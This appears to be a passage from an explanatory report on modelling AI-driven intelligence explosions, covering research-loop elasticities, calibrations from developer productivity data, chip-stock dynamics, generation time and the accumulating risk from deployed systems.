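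The growth rate of efficiency is $\dot{A}/A$, so a 1 per cent rise in $A$ changes it by about $\mathcal{E}-1$ per cent. If the total is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent, and progress gradually fizzles out. A total of 1.2 raises it by 15 per cent per doubling. A total of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth. Self-sustaining acceleration, which means growth whose rate keeps rising although outside inputs are held constant, therefore requires the elasticities summed over all loops to exceed one. (When several stocks accumulate at once, such as efficiency and chips bought with AI revenue, the calculation needs a matrix.)

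Automating all AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because even a fully automated laboratory would slow down if ideas got harder to find fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good was more confident, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off such an explosion.

### How the exponent changes the path

When the elasticities and outside inputs are constant, the whole system reduces to $dA/dt = kA^r$, where $r$ is the total elasticity. With $k=1$ and a starting level of 1, the solution is

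$$A(t) = \left[1+(1-r)\,t\right]^{1/(1-r)},$$

or $e^t$ if $r$ is exactly 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Exponent | Level at $t=0.5$ | At $t=1$ | At $t=1.5$ | At $t=1.8$ | Time from level 10 to level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0$ (no loop) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.8 | 90 |
| $r=0.5$ | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| $r=1$ | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| $r=1.5$ | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 100 | 0.43 |

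At $t=0.5$, all four levels lie between 1.5 and 1.8, so they would be hard to distinguish using measurements with an error of 10 per cent. At $t=1.8$, the highest level is 36 times the lowest.

The exponent also changes the risk totals, because the speed of progress is no longer constant. Under state risk with the same hazard rate at every level, a loop with $r=1.5$ makes cumulative risk from level 1 to level 100 55 times smaller, because the climb takes 1.8 units of time instead of 99. Under transition risk that rises with the square of speed, the loop makes the total about 400 times larger. Safety work that needs calendar time has less of it under either kind of risk. Work that starts at level 10 has 90 units of time before level 100 without the loop, but less than half a unit with $r=1.5$.

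With $r=1.5$, the formula gives an infinite level at $t=2$. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, since some limit would make the model fail first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also shows that growth can accelerate without becoming infinite at a finite date. If $dA/dt = A\log A$, the total elasticity always exceeds 1 but falls towards 1 as $A$ grows. Starting from 2, $A$ reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 167 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. Ord adds that growth could become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, shrank towards zero.

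### An estimate for 2026

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI labour and computation for experiments into one quantity, research effort $R$. If the direct elasticity $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$ is below 1, subtracting it from both sides of the condition and dividing by what remains gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}\;\cdot\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\cdot\;\varepsilon_{C,A} \;>\; 1.$$

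The first factor is the return to research, $\lambda/\beta$ in Jones's notation. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

The last factor is how much capability rises with efficiency. The paper measures capability as the exponential of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. This makes the elasticity about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 index points, as doubling the computation used for training would.

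The middle factor, the response of research effort to capability, is the hardest to measure. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

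The estimated actual gain is about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not show conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points gives the 9 per cent figure. The product of the three factors is then $1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5$, or about 0.59, which is below the threshold.

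The first two factors are both uncertain enough to change the answer. The paper lists estimates of annual efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for all algorithmic improvements together. It also cites a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which technical workers reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows the recalculated product, with research effort still tripling each year.

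| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Product if AI made staff 4 times as productive | Product if AI made staff twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.23 | 0.60 |

Only one of the eight combinations gives a product above 1, and it combines the fastest efficiency growth with a productivity figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Faster growth in research effort would lower every product. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. On the other hand, the estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024 and may be out of date.

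The value of 6.5 also depends on the assumption that better algorithms and more computation are interchangeable. The economists infer that value from models trained with different amounts of computation. They cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that many algorithmic advances help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a company with a fixed supply of chips would gain less from better algorithms than the estimate implies.

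They nevertheless think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project, Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised productivity by 3 per cent each, the last eight must have raised it by about 15 per cent each to produce a fourfold gain overall. The loop would then be near the threshold now. The 9 per cent average is therefore better evidence about the past two years than about the latest models.

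### Full automation

The September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, considers what would happen once AI can do all of the research. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They assume that the effective number of automated researchers is proportional to $A$. Doubling efficiency then doubles research labour, and Jones's equation becomes

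$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research, exceeds 1. For three fields of AI research, they cite central estimates of it from 1.2 to 1.9. (They call this ratio $r$, but it is not the exponent $r$ in the table of growth paths.) On average, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

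This result depends heavily on the return to research staying above 1. Full automation would not cause acceleration if the return were below 1, and the 90 per cent intervals for two of the three fields include such values. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which contradicts Jones's assumption about duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is set to 1 and the ratio is kept the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If $\lambda$ is set to 1 but $\beta$ stays at 1.01, there is no acceleration.

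Both September papers can be right, because they describe different degrees of automation. The last two factors in the calibration multiply to about 0.59 in 2026. Under full automation they would multiply to 1, so a return of 1 would put the loop exactly at the threshold, and a return of 1.2 to 1.9 would put it above. Chan and colleagues agree that current productivity gains are too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they expect the gap to narrow.

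### Efficiency and capability

If a model multiplies the number of researchers by their productivity, enough weak researchers can match one strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, finds this implausible for AI research because it implies that enough first-year students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

The alternative model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computation used to run it, rather than train it. The tasks are complements, so slow progress on some holds back the rest.

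Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers. Under the model's baseline values, if AI can do half the tasks, research output can rise at most 5.9-fold, however much AI labour the company has. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. But if the company has only enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, total output can at most double, even if AI can do nearly every task. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

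Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour, which is 0.92/0.86, or about 1.07. At that return, each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the threshold of 2.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could still do. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

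To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew values for the six inputs 200,000 times from ranges in the literature. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. The ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree rather than how likely each value is, so this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A firmer result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

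The result concerns the long run, after AI has taken over most tasks, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the loop is below the threshold today. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computation needed for experiments, and that need could prevent an explosion that the model allows. Humans still do some tasks in the model at every level of technology, so it can't represent full automation. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any human as only a gain in efficiency, which may understate what such a system could do.

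### Figures from the developers

AI companies hold the best data on this loop. In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. At the second-highest level, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated with people or took a larger role in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

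The index covers 378 categories of work, weighted by the staff time spent on each. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or use them in their own models. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

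A share of work is also not an elasticity. If the work that Claude leads took no time, the remaining 74 per cent would still take as long as before, and research would be 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. The 1.35 figure leaves out any time Claude saves on tasks where it only collaborates, so it isn't an upper limit on the total speed-up.

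Estimates of the effect on overall progress differ more. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged that AI was not close to doubling the pace of progress, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double in pace if research labour became about five times as fast, where Anthropic's figures imply about 40 times. If the pace of progress follows a power law in labour speed, a fourfold gain in labour speed makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

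More recent reports suggest a larger effect. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a METR report on an acceleration at Anthropic that began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it. Outsiders can't easily check the report because it relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal index of capability.

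Even a doubled pace would not show that the loop can sustain itself. Let $P$ be the three-factor product from the calibration, and suppose it is below 1. While outside inputs keep growing steadily, each gain in efficiency produces a further gain $P$ times as large, then another $P^2$ times as large, and so on. The growth rate settles at

$$g = \frac{g_0}{1-P},$$

where $g_0$ is the rate without the loop. A product of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace, and 0.59 multiplies it by 2.4. If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down in both cases. A model that left out the loop would predict less than half the actual growth rate at 0.59, although the loop would still be too weak for self-sustaining acceleration.

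If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, the formula gives a product of roughly 0.4. The true value could be higher if the pace is still rising. It could also be higher if growth in training computation accounts for much of the increase in capability, because algorithmic progress would then have sped up by more than the overall pace.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He points out that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and he sees no acceleration yet in overall progress. His range corresponds to a product between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up steady progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. In the calibration, that would mean AI had made staff about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead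 of four times. The dispute is largely about how much AI helps researchers in practice. METR's finding, if it holds up, counts against the lower end of Naam's range.

Evidence about productivity is thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic judged what Claude Opus 4.6 could do mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the path of automated AI research. The calibration currently relies on guesses about how much companies spend on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers, so companies could help considerably by publishing these figures.

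### Bottlenecks and temporary spurts

Elasticities can also change as research proceeds, so acceleration may start and then stop. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only the second.

| Efficiency of the second process | Total computation needed | Overall efficiency | Elasticity of overall efficiency to the second process |
|---|---|---|---|
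| 1 (start) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01 |

The first tenfold improvement in the second process nearly doubles overall efficiency, but the next adds only 9 per cent. The loop weakens because further improvements to that process have little effect, and even unlimited improvement could not more than double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A spurt can also end at a natural ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Someone who measured the loop during a spurt might find it above the threshold and wrongly expect the acceleration to continue.

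In an experiment by METR, AI agents showed a similar pattern when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns diminished less steeply, with each further 1 per cent of speed taking about 2,500 dollars of labour. The curve of the agents' progress came from a single run, so it shows that returns can collapse but not how often they do.

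A shortage of computation could weaken the loop in two ways. First, researchers need chips to test ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that a purely software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may not have to grow that much, since researchers can already predict some results of large runs from small ones. Second, better algorithms may need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of $A$ and $T$, multiplied by $T$, where $T$ is training computation. With $T$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing. Companies short of chips might respond by looking for algorithms that work well in small runs, which they have had little reason to do while their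 supply was growing.

Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate training data themselves, but Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Progress might therefore accelerate in those fields while other abilities improve more slowly. The loop could still keep running, because AI research relies heavily on coding. A risk model that measured technology only by algorithmic efficiency would then overstate the growth of dangers that depend on those other abilities.

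Some steps also take time no matter how good the researchers are. A large training run can last three months or more. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient algorithms can shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either would speed up the loop.

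## Chips, revenue and the time each loop takes

The estimates for AI research treat computing power as an outside input. But companies pay for their chips with money from customers and investors, and better AI brings in more of that money. This creates a second loop through the economy, which usually takes longer because somebody has to make and install the chips.

### Computing power as a stock

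Purchases add to the stock of installed computing power, while retirement and failure reduce it. A hypothetical stock of 100 units with a five-year life loses a fifth of its units each year. At first, companies buy 60 units a year and lose 20, so the stock grows by 40. Then purchases halve to 30 a year.

| Year after the cut | Bought | Retired | Installed at end of year | Capability index if it depended on purchases alone |
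|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 60 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 110 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | 118 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 23.6 | 124.4 | 50 |
| 5 | 30 | 25.9 | 133.6 | 50 |
| Long run | 30 | 30 | 150 | 50 |

After purchases are cut from 60 to 30 units a year, the stock keeps growing, by 10 units in the first year and by less each year after that, because a larger stock loses more chips. It levels off at 150 units, when retirements equal purchases. A model that ties capability to purchases alone would predict that the cut halves capability. Without the cut, the stock would have reached 234 units after five years and eventually 300.

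A limit on chip sales acts on the flow of new chips, so its effect takes years to build up. Even a complete ban would leave 80 of the 100 units after one year and 51 after three. A limit on computing power in use acts immediately. If a government allowed only 50 of the 100 units to run AI, computing power in use would halve at once. But owners could switch the other 50 units back on as soon as the limit ended, whereas after a sales ban they would have to buy new chips to replace the ones they had lost.

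Sales restrictions on one country work in the same way. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With no way to buy or make more chips, China would keep those it has, but its share would fall to about 4 per cent within a year if the world total grew 2.6-fold, as it recently did.

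The best public estimate of the real stock is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built from company reports and analysts' figures. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. The total had passed 15 million by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Unlike the stock in the example, this total includes retired chips and some that are not yet running. For most of the database's estimates, the upper end of the 90 per cent interval is about twice the lower end.

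Leaving out retirements makes little difference while sales grow quickly. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold dates from the past year and 84 per cent from the past two. Losing a fifth of the stock each year would offset only about 12 per cent of purchases. Retirements become important when purchases level off, as in the example. The real ratio of purchases to stock is also close to the example's. If companies bought half as much next year as this year, the stock would therefore still grow by about 30 per cent before retirements.

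The stock has also taken time to reflect slower growth in its inflow. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, when additions grew 2.7-fold, and by November 2026 its latest annual growth had fallen to 2.6-fold.

### From capability to money to chips

In the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, more capable AI raises output, and part of the output pays for chips. Companies use the chips to train models, run experiments and run AI systems that do research, all of which lead to more capable AI. Output can mean a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. If it means a company's revenue, the loop can work even if AI has little effect on the wider economy, because a growing company can afford more chips. Data form a parallel loop, since companies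 can spend revenue on training data, and an economy that uses more AI generates more data.

The table lists current figures for the quantities in this loop. The capital spending figures come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and *Our latest work*.

| Quantity | Stock or flow | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips delivered so far | Stock | Over 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026 | Epoch AI |
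| Computing power added per quarter | Flow | Growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom | Flow | 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | Flow | Four times its level when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, as of February 2026 | Epoch AI |
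| Revenue of AI companies | Flow | Roughly tripling each year, with Anthropic an outlier | Cunningham and colleagues |

Capital spending quadrupled in about three years, growing roughly 1.6-fold a year, while additions of computing power grew faster. Cheaper computation and a shift in spending towards AI probably account for much of the difference. Measured growth also depends on the unit. The number of Google chips that Broadcom shipped rose by 65 per cent in the quarter when their combined computing power doubled. If chips are rated by how well they run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year instead of 2.6-fold.

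AI companies finance most of their spending through outside investment rather than revenue, so the loop depends largely on investors' expectations. Investors can pay for chips before customers do, which shortens the delay, but they can also lose confidence while AI is still improving. Chip purchases would then fall, and the stock of chips would behave as in the example. The large cloud companies also have less spare cash than before. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which further growth would require borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

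More money also doesn't always buy more computing power. In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips. When suppliers can't expand, extra demand mainly raises prices. A single company can still grow by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. At those rates, a company that began with a tenth of the world's computing power would own all of it after eight years, so no company can keep growing this way indefinitely.

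The loop that runs through GDP looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. Spending on AI can't keep growing much faster than the economy that finances it unless AI makes the economy grow faster too.

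### When several stocks feed one another

Growth in a single stock accelerates if a 1 per cent rise in the stock raises its inflow by more than 1 per cent. Efficiency, chips and data also raise one another's inflows, so testing each stock separately can miss an acceleration. The working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) gives a general test.

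Suppose every stock rises by a small percentage, though not necessarily the same one. Choose the percentages so that each inflow rises by the same multiple of the rise in its own stock. If that multiple exceeds 1, every inflow grows by a larger percentage than the stock it fills, and growth accelerates. In symbols, let $X_i$ be the stocks and collect the elasticities of their inflows in a feedback matrix $M$:

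$$M_{ij} = \frac{d\log \dot{X}_i}{d\log X_j}, \qquad \text{with acceleration if } \rho(M) > 1.$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is the percentage change in the inflow of stock $i$ when stock $j$ rises by 1 per cent. The multiple, $\rho(M)$, is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue.

In an invented example with two stocks, efficiency and chips, a 1 per cent rise in either stock raises its own inflow by 0.5 per cent and the other's by 0.6 per cent:

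$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(M) = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.$$

If both stocks rise by 1 per cent, both inflows rise by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. No single loop is strong enough to cause this. Each stock's effect on itself has a strength of only 0.5, and the loop from efficiency to chips and back has a strength of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Together the loops accelerate growth because both stocks increase each inflow.

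If both stocks and both inflows start at 1, each stock reaches 2.9 after one unit of time and 1,024 after five. With chips fixed at their starting level, efficiency reaches 2.25 after one unit and 12.25 after five. A model without the economic loop would therefore be roughly right at first but would later greatly underestimate efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the test to five stocks: algorithmic efficiency $A$, data $D$, and computing power for training ($T$), for experiments ($E$) and for running AI researchers ($K$). They assume that additions to data and computing power rise in proportion to output $Y$. If neither efficiency's direct effect on itself nor the second term below exceeds 1 alone, growth accelerates when

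$$P + m\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + m\,q\,(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}) > 1.$$

Here $P$ is the strength of the research loop (about 0.59 in their data), and $m$ is the elasticity of output with respect to capability. The factor $q = \varepsilon_{C,A}/(1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A})$ converts faster algorithmic improvement into capability. The second term represents spending on training and data, which makes models more capable directly. The third represents spending on computing power for research, which makes them more capable by improving the algorithms.

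They have not estimated the economic terms, but a rough calculation shows how much these terms could matter. If $P$ is 0.59, the other two terms must add up to at least 0.41. The elasticity of capability with respect to training computation is about 6.5, so training alone could supply 0.41 if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the money available for chips by about 6 per cent. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which came out more than a year apart, that money would grow 2.7-fold.

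Such a response is plausible because AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. It could still be smaller, because revenue also grows when companies sell existing models to new customers, and chip makers may not keep up with larger budgets. So the loops together could be above the threshold while the research loop is below it, but this is far from established.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automated software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

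The same arithmetic applies if the two stocks in the example are the efficiency of two companies that learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when organizations share improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even if no single organization could alone. In the two-stock example, an auditor who measured only one company's response to its own improvements would find 0.5 and miss the acceleration.

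### Generation time

These conditions show whether growth accelerates, but not how soon. They also assume that every gain takes effect immediately. In practice, a better model must contribute to research before the results can improve the next model. The economic loop has more steps, because companies must sell the model, order chips and wait for delivery. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

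Ord argued in August 2026 that the generation time, or how long one trip around the research loop takes, determines whether capability could become infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. He replaces the smooth equation $dA/dt = f(A)$ with separate rounds:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n),$$

where $A_n$ is capability after $n$ rounds. If each round takes the same time, only finitely many can finish before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability therefore stays finite at every date, however large the gains.

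For example, let $f(A) = A^2$ and start from 1. The smooth equation gives infinite capability at $t=1$. If each round takes one unit of time, capability is 2 at $t=1$, 6 at $t=2$ and about 3.3 million at $t=5$. If rounds are a tenth as long and each adds a tenth as much at a given level of capability, capability is 6.1 at $t=1$ but has more than a hundred digits at $t=2$. A fixed generation time keeps capability finite but does not guarantee that progress is slow.

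The result changes if each round takes half as long as the last. Rounds of 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 12 months, so infinitely many fit in a year. The table compares this case with others, assuming each round doubles capability.

| Generation time | Rounds completed by month 12 | Capability at month 12 | Capability at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
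| 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on ($6/n$) | 3 | 8 times | about 1 billion times |
| Halves each round, but never below 1 month | 4 | 16 times | 65,536 times |
| Halves each round without limit | infinitely many | infinite | no value |

In the second row the rounds also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because the sum of $6/n$ grows without limit. Ord's general result is that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

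$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \left(A_{n+1}-A_n\right) = \infty,$$

where $T_n$ is the length of round $n$. In words, the lengths of the rounds must have a finite sum, and the gains must add up without limit. A fixed gain per round is enough for the second condition. Conversely, even enormous gains can't produce a singularity if the lengths have an infinite sum.

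Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with an early model of this kind, from 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the total time for all the doublings approaches four years. The model assumes that all the work gets faster, including manufacturing the new chips.

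Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which is what charts of AI progress usually show. Suppose every round takes six months, and the first doubles capability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by 16. The doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then 1.5, although the generation time stays at six months and capability is finite at every date. A falling doubling time is evidence of acceleration, but it can't show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

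### What keeps the rounds from getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. A better method for the main training run takes months to have an effect, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

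Companies must finish a training run before they can use the resulting model, however efficient their algorithms are. Researchers also often have to wait for the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Adding more AI researchers would not remove this wait, and if they shared a fixed supply of chips, they might also have to queue to run experiments. Epoch AI has argued that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a technological singularity.

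Chip production is slower still. Manufacturers need factories, packaging and memory, and Epoch AI notes that even delivered chips may take more time to come online. If the research loop took weeks and the chip loop took a year or more, the stock of chips would hardly change during many rounds of research. Over that period, acceleration would depend on the research loop alone, even if the condition for all the stocks together were met. The economic loop could strengthen growth over several years, but it couldn't supply the chips for an explosion lasting a few months.

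If generation time has a minimum and each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again but much faster, until it levels off as capability approaches some upper limit. In the row of the table with a one-month minimum, the acceleration ends after three rounds, and capability then doubles every month. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that the length of the development cycle limits amplification once research is fast enough, and that increasing research difficulty can later end the amplification.

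This means that models written as smooth differential equations work best while capability changes little within one round. They become unreliable near a singularity, where the predicted change within a round is enormous. The six-year date from the simulation by Davidson and colleagues is therefore better read as a sign of very rapid growth than as a forecast of infinite output. A modeller can add a delay to the differential equation, writing $\dot{A}(t) = f(A(t-T))$, so that today's progress depends on capability $T$ units of time ago. With a fixed delay, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date.

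The choice of measure can also mislead, because some measures can become infinite while a system's abilities are still limited. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite at 100 per cent reliability. A system may be able to reach that on a narrow set of tasks. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect performance on the kind of tasks METR uses, but the system might still be worse than people at learning new skills.

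Even a measured elasticity above 1 wouldn't show that growth will reach infinity, because that depends on returns at levels of capability nobody has observed and on how far the generation time can fall. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. These figures would also help with less extreme forecasts. If AI made progress ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, researchers would have only a tenth as long to do safety work that needs calendar time before each new level of capability.

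## Deployed systems as an accumulating source of risk

Faster research would bring out new AI models more often, but an old model can still cause harm after its successor is released. People may keep using it for years, and each year of use gives another chance of an accident or an attack. The number of incidents can therefore depend on all the systems in use, not only the newest ones.

The installed base is the stock of AI systems in use or freely available at a given time. Releases fill it and withdrawals drain it:

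$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r - \frac{S}{\tau}, \qquad \text{incidents per year} = aS.$$

Here $S$ is the number of systems in use (no longer the survival probability), $r$ is releases per year and $\tau$ (tau) is the average lifetime of a system in years. The incident rate $a$ is the number of incidents per system-year, where a system-year is one system in use for one year. Most incidents would not be catastrophes. If one in a hundred were, the hazard rate would be about $0.01aS$, and it would rise and fall with $S$.

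### Ten releases a year

Suppose companies release ten systems a year, starting from none, and each system causes 0.01 incidents per year of use.

| End of year | Systems (one-year lifetime) | Incidents so far | Systems (no withdrawal) | Incidents so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 0.11 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 0.40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 100 | 5.00 |

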